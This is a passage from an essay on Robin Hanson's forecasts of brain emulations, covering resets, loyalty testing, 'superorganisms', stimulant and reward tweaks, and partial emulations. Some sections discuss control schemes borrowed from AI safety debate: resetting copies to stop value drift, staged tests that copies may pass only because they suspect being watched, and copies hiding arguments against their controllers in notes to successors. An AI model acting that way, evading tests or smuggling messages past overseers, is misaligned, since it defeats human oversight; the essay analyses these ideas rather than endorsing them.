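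Hanson replied the next day in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*. He argued that people with an ordinary range of personalities have lived in poor cultures that accepted mass slavery, the killing of elderly people who could no longer work, and the starvation of the poor. Most of those cultures, he said, were not totalitarian, and they found ways for people to accept death when their time had come. He thinks only a rich society can afford "luxurious attitudes" about death. But an owner with millions of Alices to evict needs them to agree, and Hanson's examples are better evidence that societies have tolerated such deaths than that the people who died agreed to them.

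Hanson also listed practical precautions that stop short of slavery. Owners could fit hardware with devices that locate and disable it when the rent stops. They could release new versions gradually and avoid housing together many copies that would go out of date at the same time, so that there was never a good time to rebel. They could train a clan in several skills so that no single market change would ruin it. They could also choose ems with no history of revolt, real or simulated, and let other copies of the same em own the hardware and shut it off. Some ems might hold out for a promise of retirement, perhaps an endless one at low speed, but Hanson thought cultures that avoided such promises and still had few revolts would outcompete the rest.

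Shulman agreed that the precautions might work, which worried him. If owners can reliably get whole lineages to accept being switched off, he argued, somebody could use the same methods to build an em population that would help seize control of the world. Hanson thought this went far beyond repossessing hardware and checking a worker's record. They also disagreed about consent. Hanson said that possible people would prefer a chance at a short life to no life if they could take part in the bargain, and Shulman replied that they cannot take part.

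### Resets and the problem of changing loyalties

Both sides of that exchange assumed that ems would go on changing, and that some might turn against their employers. Shulman's 2010 paper describes preventing this by resetting them. A reset ends a running copy and starts a new one from an earlier saved state. In *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a piece of fiction about an uploaded mind that licenses its own copies in advance, rolling a copy back counts as much the same as deleting it. Everything above about ending a spur therefore applies to the copy that a reset ends.

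Resets can keep ems at their best, as when the hospital started every copy of its surgeon from a state saved on a morning when the surgeon was rested. Shulman suggests saving an em's state regularly and restarting it from the state in which it worked best. If a job took longer than that peak lasted, the em would first study the material, and the operator would then save it again and start each remaining piece from the new state. Shulman thinks this could increase output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.

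Loyalty is the more important use. The method depends on the fact that copies of one saved state begin with the same motives, so anything an employer learns about some of them applies to the others:

1. The employer saves an em and makes a batch of test copies.
2. It gives them psychological tests, puts them in staged situations such as an offer of a bribe, and inspects their software directly.
3. If they behave well, it starts as many working copies as it needs from the same saved state.
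4. It ends each working copy after a limited time, before experience can change its values, and starts a replacement.

A human recruit who has faced one staged bribe will be on guard against the next, but an employer can repeat the test on fresh copies of an em that have never seen it. Suppose 3,000 copies are each offered the bribe in slightly different circumstances, and none takes it. By a standard statistical rule, the employer can be about 95% confident that fewer than one copy in 1,000 would take a bribe in situations like those. If the copies suspect that employers stage such offers, as Hanson thinks ems often would, the test measures only how they behave when they think somebody is watching.

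How long a copy can safely run is an open question. Hardly anyone's values change in an hour of ordinary work, but they might change in an hour spent reading a persuasive letter from a rebel. An employer could choose the interval between restarts by running a batch of copies for a week, testing them every hour, and seeing when they began to differ.

Shulman also imagines firms trying out teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keeping the best performers as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. Firms could experiment with the emulation software in the same way. He expects most such changes to leave ems impaired or mentally ill, and a firm would need to delete the failures to make the search affordable. It is much harder to defend these deletions by comparing them to forgetting an evening, because the copies may go through something terrible before they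 are deleted.

### Superorganisms

Shulman calls a group of related ems a "superorganism" if its members are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, like ants in a colony or cells in a body. He argues that competition would favour such groups, because members who didn't object to deletion could use every method above, while ems who cared about their own survival would try to escape.

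When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a lineage that is even modestly more productive can outbid others for machines, and ems that insist on their own survival will no longer be able to afford to run. Shulman adds that a group with stable, shared values could limit its own numbers. A firm that develops a better em loses most of the profit if the em's copies keep multiplying until wages fall again. An ordinary developer would need patents and courts to limit copying, but members of a superorganism would limit it voluntarily.

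Countries might also face pressure to allow superorganisms. Shulman supposes that an em economy could double in size within weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms might soon overpower one that banned them. Superorganisms would also have an advantage in war. In his example, either of two powers could completely destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Ems who cared about themselves would each see this as a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could rebuild its numbers on captured hardware and would treat the loss like its everyday deletions.

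Resets could also make treaties easier to keep. Two rival states could each place copies in a joint inspection team inside the other's territory. Both states could check the program that housed the team, and the team would send out only short, public messages. If the operators regularly reset the inspectors to a saved state, neither side would need to fear that they would carry military secrets home. Shulman thinks a government could run one loyal copy for every resident. Such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship, because resets preserve whatever values the saved state holds.

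Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would suit these groups. An example is a soldier who would give her life for her country, and would do so a hundred million times if another copy took up her projects. Someone who cared only about her own successors would also have reason to move toward such views. If she expects to split in two and cares equally about both copies, her wishes are most likely to come true if each copy cares as much about the other as about itself.

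### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepts that copies of one trained em would find it a bit easier to work together, but he doubts that this would lead to economy-wide groups of ems who share one set of values.

His most practical objection is that a group of brief copies loses what each one learns, as spurs do. The em that is best at the average task may also be much worse at each particular task than a copy that has had time to specialise.

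Hanson also thinks shared values would take more resources to maintain than Shulman supposes. He thinks Shulman seems to picture values as a small file that a large mind could store anywhere with almost no resources. Hanson suggests that values may be tangled up with everything else a mind has learned. Parts of a large system that adapt to different circumstances would then drift apart in their aims too, and finding and correcting the differences may take a lot of work. Loyalty in living things and firms follows a similar pattern, strong within one body or team and much weaker across a species or nation. Humans are already well adapted to loyal teams, and making them more loyal might reduce other abilities, such as mental agility.

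He argues that most of the gains Shulman describes are available more cheaply through property rights, contracts and trade. Farmers who could not get enough food from their land have always faced starvation, and nobody had to make them devoted to the survival of better farmers. Ems would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by other clans, and applying the same rules among copies of one em would cost little extra.

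The objection about cost is weaker against resets than against other ways of keeping values the same. An employer who resets an em does not have to find out whether its values have changed, or where in the brain the change lies. Resetting is simple and reliable, but it erases everything the em learned that day, which brings back Hanson's point about innovation. Employers would have to choose between stable loyalty and accumulated experience, and the better choice would depend on the job. A guard or a treaty inspector does roughly the same thing every day and could do great damage by changing sides, whereas a software developer or a scientist is valuable mostly for what she learned recently. Superorganisms therefore look more likely in policing, armies and government than across the whole economy, though they would still control a good deal.

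### Passing notes to the next copy

An employer might hope to keep both loyalty and experience by letting each copy write to its successor. People who discuss AI safety have considered an extreme version, in which engineers scan a scientist with Gandhi's ethics and Einstein's ability, run him at enormous speed and put him to work on making the world safe. Every subjective hour, the engineers reset him to the original saved state so that power has no time to corrupt him. He can leave the next copy nothing more elaborate than a virtual book or library.

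Reading the notes takes time. At 250 words a minute, a copy that spent half of its hour reading would get through 7,500 words, about the length of a long magazine article. After a thousand hours of research, the previous copies' findings would have to fit into that space, or be indexed so that each copy could find the few pages it needed. As the scientist discovers more, each copy spends more of its hour catching up. Lengthening the interval to a week would leave more time for research after the reading, but it would also give his values more time to change.

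Notes can also preserve the changes in attitude that resets are meant to remove. A copy that came to resent the arrangement could hide an argument against it in the notes, and the next copy, who reasons in the same way, might find the argument convincing and improve on it. An employer could have the notes censored, but the censor would have to read and understand all of them and remember more than the copies do, so the censor's own values could drift. Even honest notes would pass on conclusions without the experiences that led to them, so each copy would have to trust its predecessors.

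### What a reset mind loses

During the hour or day it runs, a reset copy is as much one person as the spur was, and the loss of unity appears only over longer periods.

People revise what they value largely by living with the consequences of what they did, and resetting an em to the same saved state every day prevents this. A person who quarrels with her brother may come to see, over a few months, that she was partly in the wrong. If an employer saved her the morning after the quarrel, every copy would wake up angry, and any copy that began to soften would be ended that evening. A sensible employer would save her on a happier morning, but the copies would be no more able to outgrow their contentment than their anger. The owner of a reset em sees this kind of change as drift, which the reset is meant to stop.

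The copies have no life story in the usual sense. They share a long childhood and career up to the saved moment, and then each has a single day that no later day builds on. A reset em can finish a contract, but it cannot carry out a ten-year plan, keep up a friendship or make amends. Whoever controlled the notes, the schedule and the choice of saved state could still pursue long-term aims, because these would persist across resets, and the copies would supply the work.

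The law might come to treat a group of copies as one person. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* proposed giving each lineage one vote, a basic income and shared liability for crimes, however many copies it contained, and leaving it to govern itself. Another pointed out that the law would then have to distinguish members the group could kill from members free to leave, even though copies diverge gradually. He added that if a group may end its members without penalty, it is hard to see what would stop it from abusing them. Frequent resets would make the two kinds of member easy to distinguish, because no copy would last long enough to diverge much. Members could still object to how the group used them, but each reset would erase their objections.

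## Changing what an emulation wants and attends to

A reset restores the wishes an em had on a chosen morning, whereas a tweak changes the wishes themselves. Suppose the contract lawyer is good at her job but often thinks about a painting she wants to finish. Her employer could restart her every day from a morning when she wasn't thinking about the painting. It could also reduce her interest in painting, increase her interest in contracts, and leave the rest of her unchanged.

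Hanson assumes that engineers will understand the brain poorly, so he expects them to make only shallow changes to an emulation's desires and attention. In his 1994 essay, he compared this with evolution, which has mostly left old brain systems alone and wrapped new ones around them. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, thinks shallow changes would be enough to clear a mind of everything except work. The two disagree mainly about whether an employer would gain by doing that.

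### Drugs without a body

Most tweaks would work like psychiatric drugs, and some might simulate a known drug's effect on brain cells. In *Book Review*, Alexander compares the engineers to someone who can't write a web page but can poke at the code until they find the line that sets the background colour.

A stimulant pill spreads through the whole brain and body, and may strain the heart. An em has no heart, and an engineer could apply a simulated stimulant to one small region of its brain, withdraw it at will, and restore a saved copy if the em came to harm. Alexander thinks many of a stimulant's unwanted mental effects arise in areas that its benefits don't depend on, so careful targeting would remove those effects too.

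Any working em would include the means to change what it wants and attends to. Stimulants act mainly on dopamine and norepinephrine, two of the chemicals that today's brain models mostly leave out but an em would need. Hanson expected early uploads to go mad or attempt suicide if details such as the hormonal control of emotion were wrong. Builders of an em fit for work would therefore already have these chemicals in their software. They could raise the dopamine in one region by changing some numbers, though they would first have to find out which ones.

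They could find out through the kind of mass experiment on copies that Shulman describes. Alexander points out that such trials would avoid the two things that slow brain research today, the danger of altering a living brain and the laws against trying. Suppose a firm makes 200 copies of the lawyer from one saved state, tweaks half of them, and gives them all the same contract for an hour. Any consistent difference between the halves must come from the tweak. The trial takes 200 subjective hours and so costs 200*c*. If the tweak raises output by 1% and the clan then works ten million hours, the clan gains the equivalent of 100,000 hours of work.

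A one-hour trial would miss slow harms, such as a worker becoming obsessive after six months. Running 100 tweaked copies for a subjective year would reveal more but cost about 877,000*c*, far more than the tweak is worth in this example. A firm could avoid this expense by tweaking only its spurs, which end before slow harms can appear. Spurs would then get the strongest tweaks, while continuing copies would get the mildest, to protect their long careers. Since most ems are spurs at any moment, most running minds could be heavily tweaked even if the continuing copy of the lawyer had hardly changed.

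### Less interest in sex, art and children

Hanson thinks ems are more likely to have weaker inclinations, "such as for art, sex, or parenting", than to lose a large ability. An em with a weaker inclination to art could still draw, but would rarely want to. All three take up time, and a firm that needs another worker can copy an adult, so an em economy could manage with very little of any of them.

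Hanson's most detailed example is sex. Ems might use tweaks that act like castration, perhaps for limited periods and with a switch they control themselves. The effect would probably be incomplete, because many eunuchs in history wanted to marry and had active sex lives. In his book, Hanson therefore assumes that ems keep a modestly strong desire for sex and love. He also says that a world in which ems suppressed sex would be harder to analyse, so the assumption is partly a convenience and is weak evidence about what employers would want.

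Alexander expects ems to suppress sex about ten minutes after they arrive. A high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do much the same to people. Employers might also want such a tweak to prevent heartbreak. In the *Introduction* to his book, Hanson suggests that firms may replace lovesick or depressed ems with versions saved before the trouble began, rather than try to cure them. The firm would lose whatever the em had learned since then, and a tweak that prevented lovesickness would avoid that loss.

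An emulation changed in these ways would still be recognisable as a person. Many people today have little interest in sex, art or children, and Hanson places almost all ems near the range of human variation. Alexander worries about where a long series of such changes would lead.

### Alexander's path to an economy without people

Alexander describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys a car to take her child to football. The company replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a program that searches for better designs, and its chief executive with a program that runs businesses. Each replacement raises profits. Eventually the only investors are automated banks, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated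 factories. The economy still grows, but nobody wants anything from it. Alexander calls this the "Ascended Economy" and says the idea owes much to his reading of the philosopher Nick Land.

He places the em economy partway along this path, because it keeps human minds but removes some of what makes them human. Two small changes would take it most of the rest of the way.

One possible change is a permanent, precisely targeted stimulant. Alexander mentions a song by Zack Davis about an em who drafts contracts and starts to wonder about philosophy on the job. With a good enough stimulant, the employer could raise his dose instead of ending him. Alexander fears that workers would become "neurologically incapable of having their minds drift off".

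The other tweak acts on the brain's reward centres. Surgeons can already stimulate these areas directly, a practice called wireheading, and in an em the operation would take a line of code. Ems who controlled their own reward centres would not need leisure, because they could feel pleasure whenever they liked. Employers who held the controls could make ems feel pleasure when they draft contracts, which Alexander thinks would be more abject than slavery. Combining the two tweaks would produce workers who never think about anything except their task and never want to. He sees "almost no interesting difference" between a world of such workers and the Ascended Economy, and isn't sure what it would mean for them to be conscious, since they would do nothing interesting with their consciousness.

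Hanson's reasons for expecting little slavery do not address the point about reward centres. He argues that wages in an em economy would already be so low that owning workers would add little profit. But slave owners profit by paying less for each hour of work, whereas an employer who controlled a worker's pleasure would try to get more work out of each hour. Slaves also tend to be poor workers because they are unwilling, and controlling a worker's reward centres would remove that unwillingness.

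The employer would still have to know what to reward. If the lawyer feels a rush of pleasure whenever she marks a contract as finished, she will come to want contracts marked as finished, even those she hasn't read. To reward good work, someone has to judge whether it is good, which firms already find difficult when they set bonuses. A lawyer who cares about her client will check things that nobody thought to measure. Reward control would therefore work best in jobs whose results are easy to check, and an employer who used it for harder jobs might get a lawyer who is happy but does poor work.

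### The usefulness of a wandering mind

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He thought Alexander was treating work as worthless and finding value only in leisure, sex and stray thoughts. He also thought Alexander was a poor example of that view, because Alexander had a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and still found time to write long, careful essays. Hanson said an em economy would want many copies of him "pretty much just as he is". He added that most of the people we admire today are workaholics, so he could not believe we would see no value in equally hard-working ems.

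Hanson's economic argument is that the habits Alexander expects employers to remove are useful at work. Workers who take breaks get more done, and Hanson thinks this gain depends little on motivation, so a stimulant would not replace the break. Letting the mind wander takes time from the immediate task but may reveal a hidden problem or opportunity. People who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build alliances and handle office politics, and love and sex help people form and keep those alliances. Hanson argues that these habits survived because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to remove them. He doubts that thoughtless workers would be the most productive in the early em economy, but he offers no assurances about the longer run.

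Hanson gives no measurements in this reply, and he assumes that one worker has to do everything. A clan can divide these functions among its copies. The firm can replace a tired spur with a rested copy, as the hospital did with its surgeon. The continuing lawyer can handle the office politics for all her spurs. The clan could also give 990 spurs a strong stimulant and leave ten undrugged, so that their minds could wander and they could report anything useful. Hanson's argument shows that a firm would need some workers with ordinary minds, but it might need only a few.

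This division would work less well in complicated jobs. A lawyer is most likely to notice that clause 14 contradicts a letter from last March while reading clause 14. A separate copy with a wandering mind would have to read the contract too, at the same hourly cost, so the firm would do better to let the first copy's mind wander. Plumbers would probably get the stimulant first, because mending taps gives a worker fewer chances to make useful connections.

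A reader who commented on Hanson's post asked why ems should have any leisure, if leisure means time to work on whatever they like whether or not anyone will pay for it. Hanson's reply defends only profitable leisure. An employer convinced by it would give the lawyer a break only for as long as it improved her work, and would let her keep painting only if it made her a better lawyer.

### What stimulants do to healthy people

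Alexander's argument requires a stimulant that keeps people on a task without making them worse at it. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a double-blind trial with 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 35. Each person took single doses of methylphenidate (the drug in Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one per session, in four sessions at least a week apart. After each dose, they attempted eight puzzles twice each. In each puzzle, they had to choose the most valuable combination of items that a knapsack could carry, given each item's weight and value. Many ordinary tasks, such as choosing the stops on a delivery trip, are hard in the same way.

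People given methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine or modafinil tried harder on knapsack puzzles but did slightly worse. They found the best answer about half the time with or without a drug, but what they packed was worth slightly less on average with one. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as on the hardest ones after a placebo. They also moved items in and out of the knapsack about six more times per puzzle on methylphenidate, and about seven more on dextroamphetamine. Modafinil had smaller effects on time and moves, which could have been due to chance. With all three drugs, each move added less value, and the average drop was as large as if the puzzle had become 1.5 points harder on a scale from zero to four.

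The drugs hurt the strongest participants most. Those whose moves were better than average after a placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, while the weaker ones tended to rise above it. Bowman and her colleagues traced this to the start of each attempt, when people on the drugs filled the knapsack more randomly. A weaker player could make up for this by trying for longer, but a stronger player lost the advantage of a good method. This would be a problem for the employers Hanson describes, who would copy the best workers they could find. The result may not hold for every kind of work. Earlier researchers found that methylphenidate and modafinil gave mild benefits in tasks with uncertain rewards, where some random exploration helps.

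Other research gives little support to the idea that stimulants make healthy people think better. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* describes an analysis by Repantis and colleagues that combined randomised trials of methylphenidate. They found some effect on memory but no significant improvement in attention or executive function (skills such as planning and self-control). *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* reports no effect on thinking across many tests and a wide range of doses, although the drug made people feel better. Many participants scored close to the maximum without the drug, so the tests may have left little room for improvement.

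There is better evidence that stimulants change what people are willing to do. According to *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"*, Volkow and colleagues found that methylphenidate made students rate monotonous tasks, such as math exercises, as more interesting. *Effects of methamphetamine on human effort task performance* reports that a single moderate dose made healthy adults more willing to work for a reward. The increase was largest in people who had put in little effort without the drug, apparently because the drug made effort bother them less. Ems descended from workaholics would presumably gain less.

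In the same experiment, methamphetamine also improved people's mood, but those whose mood improved most were not the ones whose effort increased most, which suggests that the drug affects mood and effort in different ways. If engineers could separate the two effects, an employer could make the lawyer mind her work less without making her any happier. Whether Alexander's wireheaded workers at least enjoyed themselves, as they do in his best case, would then depend on the employer's generosity.

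An em's employer could get more out of stimulants than these trials suggest, because it would not have to use the same dose on a varied group of people. *Methylphenidate enhances or impairs the cognitive control of Pavlovian bias* describes an experiment on 100 healthy people that tested how cues linked to reward or punishment influence what someone does, whether or not following them is wise. The drug's effect depended on working memory, and in people who could hold a lot in mind at once, it strengthened the pull toward rewards and away from threats. Copies of one lawyer would have the same working memory, so a dose that suited one of them should suit all the others made from the same saved state.

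But aiming a tweak at one brain region may not remove the trade-offs. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh (2013), who passed weak electric currents through people's skulls as they learned to work with numbers. When they stimulated one area, people learned the material more easily but used it less automatically. Stimulating another area had the opposite effect. A firm might try one setting for the em it trains and another for the copies that do the job, but an em that learned under the first setting might never use the skill as fluently.

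The trials support Alexander on motives and Hanson on quality. Quite early on, employers could probably make ems more willing to do dull work, and that might be enough for routine jobs. Keeping an able em focused on a hard problem without making its method worse would take much more searching.

### Quieting the default mode network

An employer who wanted to stop minds from wandering would probably first target the default mode network, a group of brain regions that are active when people rest or daydream. Hanson discusses this network in *How Human Are Meditators?*, another Overcoming Bias post. The network switches on within a fraction of a second after someone finishes a task, and becomes less active when they turn to an outside goal such as a visual puzzle. It is involved in remembering one's past, imagining the future, judging one's own traits and feelings, guessing what others think,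 making moral judgements and following stories.

Hanson offers his own explanation for why people have so much of this activity. In *The Elephant in the Brain*, he and Kevin Simler argue that our ancestors constantly had to track how others saw them and prepare defences against accusations of breaking the group's rules, so it made sense for the brain to work on this in spare moments. He suggests that if ems could work well without managing their image so carefully, engineers might design them to spend much less time on it.

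Stopping ems' minds from wandering would save employers much less than a figure Hanson quotes might suggest. The neuroscientist Sam Harris reports in his book *Waking Up* that people said they were lost in thought 46.9% of the time. If those were lost working hours and a tweak recovered them all, each em would do about 1.9 times as much work, which is almost as large a saving as spurs offer. But the figure comes from people's own reports, and Harris doesn't present it as a measure of working time. People can also do a good deal while thinking of something else. The workaholics whom firms would choose to copy probably daydream less than most, and if Hanson is right, some of their daydreaming is useful.

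Focused mental work raises the brain's energy use by less than 5%. The total hardly changes when the default mode network quietens and other networks take over, so this figure doesn't measure how much energy the default mode network uses. If an em's computing costs behave in the same way, keeping it focused would save very little on hardware, and the benefit of a tweak would have to come from better work. To save much more on hardware, the firm would have to remove the network altogether.

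It is hard to see which jobs would benefit. The lawyer's network already becomes less active when she concentrates, so she has much of the effect an employer would want. She also needs the network's other functions, because writing a good contract requires imagining what might go wrong and what the other side secretly wants. The tweak might suit someone who checks that invoices add up, and an employer with something to hide might also like a worker who seldom asks whether the invoices are honest.

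Hanson noticed that many people work hard to achieve something similar. According to Harris, meditation reduces activity in the default mode network, especially in experienced meditators. He says people are less happy when their minds wander, even when their thoughts are pleasant. He considers freedom from the illusion of the self the deepest goal of spirituality. He also reports that expert meditators feel an unpleasant stimulus as intensely as other people do but mind it less, and show less activity in brain regions linked to anxiety while they wait for pain.

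Experienced meditators might have quiet brains because people with calmer minds are more likely to keep practising, rather than because meditation quietened them. Only a study that followed beginners over time could distinguish the two explanations. The evidence from meditators also covers much smaller changes than an engineer could make, since meditators weaken the network's influence for a while but still have the network afterwards.

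But if a tweak had the same effect as years of practice, Hanson asks, would the resulting ems have reached our highest spiritual ideals, or would they be "empty shells mostly devoid of human value"? He thinks they can't be both. One reader replied with a Zen story in which the monk Tanzan, who drinks, tells the strict monk Unsho that someone who doesn't drink is not even human. Unsho asks what he is, then, and Tanzan answers, "A Buddha." Another reader thought that dissolving the sense of self might be a good emergency exit for some people, but that an active, creative person needs a well-trained default mode network.

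### Who holds the switch

Hanson's question seems contradictory because it considers only the state of the brain. Three ems could have equally quiet default mode networks. One sets the tweak herself each morning and turns it off at lunch. Another agreed to it once, before her employer made the copy, and can't turn it off. The third em's employer adjusts it without telling her. All three may feel equally peaceful, but only the first resembles a meditator, who decides to sit down, knows why and can get up when she likes.

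The purpose also differs. Harris describes meditation as being "freely and nonjudgmentally aware of life in the present". The meditator notices a sound, a pain in her knee or a passing worry and lets each one go, while Alexander's worker is aware of only one contract. Bearing pain calmly benefits the meditator, but when an employer makes a worker calm about exhausting hours, the employer profits and the worker loses part of her reason to complain.

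Giving the em an off switch would not fully solve the problem. Hanson imagines such a switch for sexuality, where it might work well because an em who has lost interest in sex can still remember enjoying it and decide to turn it back on. But a tweak that removes the lawyer's wish to do anything but work would also remove the wish to turn the tweak off, so the lawyer would never stop, despite having every right to.

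A tweak that expires would be a better safeguard. It would lapse for an hour each week, during which the lawyer would decide in her ordinary state of mind whether to renew it. This would add one hour to the 168 her employer already pays for, or about 0.6%. She might still renew it every time because a rival would take her job if she didn't, but she would know what she was giving up and could bargain over it.

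Spurs couldn't have this protection, because a spur that starts its hour already tweaked has no ordinary state to go back to before it ends. Only the continuing lawyer can refuse on its behalf, and she has as little at stake in the tweak as in the spur's ending. The ems with the strongest tweaks would therefore have the least chance to object.

This gives little reason to think the spur would be unconscious. People on stimulants stay awake and solve puzzles, and experienced meditators describe what they feel in detail even when their sense of self has faded. An em with tweaks of about this strength would presumably be as conscious as they are, if ems are conscious at all. The lawyer's spur would see the page, remember the law, enjoy a well-drafted clause and plan the next one, all within one mind. But her employer would have chosen what she enjoys, and she would not think about the painting.

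## Removing parts of an emulated brain

A tweaked spur no longer thinks about her painting, but her employer still pays to run the parts of her brain she would use to paint it. Switching those parts off would lower the cost of the hardware itself, which neither spurs nor tweaks can do. The result would be a partial emulation, an em that lacks some of its brain regions or functions. Hanson's book has a section on these "partial minds". Scott Alexander predicts in *Book Review* that employers would go much further, and that ems would be "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman".

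### How engineers would make a partial emulation

Suppose a firm wants a copy of the contract lawyer that only needs to find risky clauses. It must find out which parts of her brain the task uses. Recording her brain while she reads would reveal little, because the whole brain is always active and concentrating changes its energy use by only a few per cent. Switching off parts of her copies' brains would work better. In 2016, neuroscientists led by Matthew Glasser divided the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, into 180 areas on each side. The firm could make 360 copies of the lawyer from one saved state, switch off a different area in each, and give them all the same contract. If a copy's report is as good as the intact lawyer's, that contract didn't require the missing area.

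Simply silencing an area can do harm even when the task doesn't need it, because other areas depend on its signals. In a living brain, for example, a tiny structure called the subthalamic nucleus helps hold back unwanted movements. A small stroke there can make a person fling an arm or leg about uncontrollably, although the muscles and the areas that command them are healthy.

Engineers would therefore have to replace the missing signals. A constant signal at the area's usual average would take the least computing. A small program trained to imitate the area's responses would be more lifelike but would take more. Hanson points out in *Reply to Jones on Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, that engineers already have good models of some of the brain's inputs and outputs, such as signals from the eyes and ears and commands to the limbs. Cochlear implants support his point, because about twenty electrodes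 can replace thousands of sensory cells in the ear well enough for many deaf people to follow speech.

Signals that pass between two areas deep inside the brain are harder to imitate, since nobody knows what most of them represent. A program could be trained to imitate them without this knowledge, but it might take over more of the work than the firm intended. When researchers at the University of Washington joined a worm's wiring to a fly's body, the trained network between them produced the walking. A program trained on enough of the lawyer's work could likewise do part of her reasoning.

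Engineers would also have to test cuts in combination, because if two areas can each do the other's job, the lawyer can lose either one but not both. A firm could test all 64,620 pairs among 360 areas, but nobody could test all of the roughly 10^108 combinations of every size. A practical search would remove the area whose loss did the least damage for the money saved, test every remaining area again, and repeat. This would take about 65,000 tests at most, but it could miss a better combination that starts with a worse first cut.

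The ability to deal with rare cases would be the hardest to protect. If one contract in a thousand contains a clause that only the removed area could handle, a firm that tests each cut on a hundred contracts has a 90% chance of missing the problem.

### What a cut is worth

Let *f* be the share of an em's running cost that remains after a cut, and *q* the share of its output that remains. Output per unit of cost is then *q*/*f* times what it was before.

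| Share of cost kept (*f*) | Share of output kept (*q*) | Output per unit of cost (*q*/*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 |

A cut lowers the cost of output whenever *q* is larger than *f*. A firm could therefore prefer a lawyer who produced a fifth less but cost a tenth as much to run, and make up the lost output with more copies. Spurs can lower the cost of an hour's work from 3*c* to about *c* for an em on an eight-hour day. Adding the deepest cut in the table would lower the cost of the same output to 0.125*c*, one twenty-fourth of the original.

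Even a small saving in processing power could be lucrative. A commenter on Overcoming Bias imagined researchers finding a way to run one em on 10% less without harming its work. Copies of that em could take over a whole industry, and the researchers could charge 5% of the copies' wages as a licence fee until somebody found a better version.

Programs that replace the missing signals would reduce these gains. If a firm removed half of the lawyer's brain but spent a tenth of the original cost on these programs, *f* would be 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the gain would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

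The formula also assumes that 80% of the output is worth 80% of the money. That is reasonable for a plumber who takes 75 minutes over an hour's job, but not for a lawyer who misses one risky clause in five. Her firm could have a whole copy check every contract. If checking an hour's work took fifteen minutes and caught every mistake, the partial lawyer and her checker would together cost 0.35*c* for an hour's work at the old standard, so the gain would be about 2.9 instead of 8. Firms would cut the most from ems whose mistakes were cheap to find.

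### Hanson's case for large cuts

In *General Evolvable Brains*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that many jobs might allow very deep cuts to an emulated brain. He starts by asking how evolution, which searches blindly, could have produced a brain that can learn to do almost anything. As a model, he uses the metabolism of single-celled organisms, the network of chemical reactions that turns food into everything a cell needs. Each reaction depends on an enzyme, and cells make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment. The surplus takes resources to make, but it lets a cell live on many foods and gives evolution spare parts to rearrange without killing the cell.

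Hanson suspects that an em who would only ever do one job could do without most of its brain, an idea that comes from the biologist Andreas Wagner's work on bacteria. Overcoming Bias' *How Does Evolution Escape Local Maxima?* quotes Wagner's figures for *E. coli*, a gut bacterium with more than 900 known reactions. When glucose is its only food, over 60% of those reactions are idle, and for more than 70%, losing the reaction would not slow growth. The bacterium keeps them because it can live on more than 80 different sources of carbon. If it only ever met glucose, it could do without most of its metabolism.

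He illustrates the value of spare parts with a puzzle about logic gates, simple components that combine signals, for example by switching on only when both of their inputs are on. The circuit has four input lines, four output lines and sixteen gates, and evolution changes one gate or wire at a time. With sixteen gates, many different wirings do exactly the same thing, so evolution can drift among them without changing what the circuit does until one more change produces something new and useful. With only four gates, there are too few equivalent wirings for this. *Evolving Complexity is Hard* (2022) reports a similar result for a method of evolving circuits called Cartesian Genetic Programming, in which drifting among equivalent designs was a very effective way to find rare and complex functions.

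Hanson says that four gates are enough to produce every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, so sixteen is four times as many as the circuit needs. That cannot be right if each gate combines two signals, as binary gates normally do. Each of the sixteen possible input patterns can lead to any of sixteen output patterns, so there are 16^16, or about 2 × 10^19, possible mappings. There are fewer than 10^16 ways to wire up four gates with two inputs each, so four gates can produce fewer than one mapping in a thousand. Wagner's point about evolution still holds, but the number of spare gates depends on the task, because a simple mapping leaves most of the sixteen unused and a difficult one may need them all.

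Hanson suggests that the human brain is more like a cell's metabolism than a skeleton, which has no spare bones waiting for a new use. He describes the brain as a very large box of mental tools that can work together in many combinations, so that learning a skill means finding a combination that works and letting the other connections lapse. He sees three signs of this design: people use smaller volumes of brain as they get better at a task, patients often recover abilities after brain damage, and some people lose half their brain without performing much worse. He concludes that engineers could probably remove the modules a job doesn't need, and that for many jobs "you might cut 50% to 90%" before performance suffered too much.

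He gives no calculation for these percentages. Going from sixteen gates to four would remove 75%, which is within his range, but nothing connects the number of gates in a puzzle to the number of spare regions in a brain. His observation about practice is also weaker than it looks, because an area that no longer stands out on a brain scan is still running. The scans show small changes from a high level of background activity.

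In the post about Wagner, Hanson raises a difficulty for his own argument. If every extra gate or enzyme is a burden, evolution should quickly discard the ones an organism isn't using, leaving no surplus. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, so idle tissue would have been a heavy burden for our ancestors. Most of the brain is therefore probably useful at some point in a human life, perhaps for learning to speak, finding the way home or noticing that a friend is lying. Hanson's argument can survive this, because a firm only needs to find parts that are idle during one kind of work. Even if a person needs every part of the lawyer's brain, an emulation that only reads contracts might be able to do without many of them.

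A reader of Overcoming Bias, writing about AI, pointed out that a car doesn't need to be able to build another car, because a factory does that. Similarly, a partial emulation of a lawyer would not need spare capacity for learning a new kind of law. The firm would keep the whole lawyer on file, train her when the law changed, and prune her again.

### Whether large cuts fit the rest of Hanson's forecast

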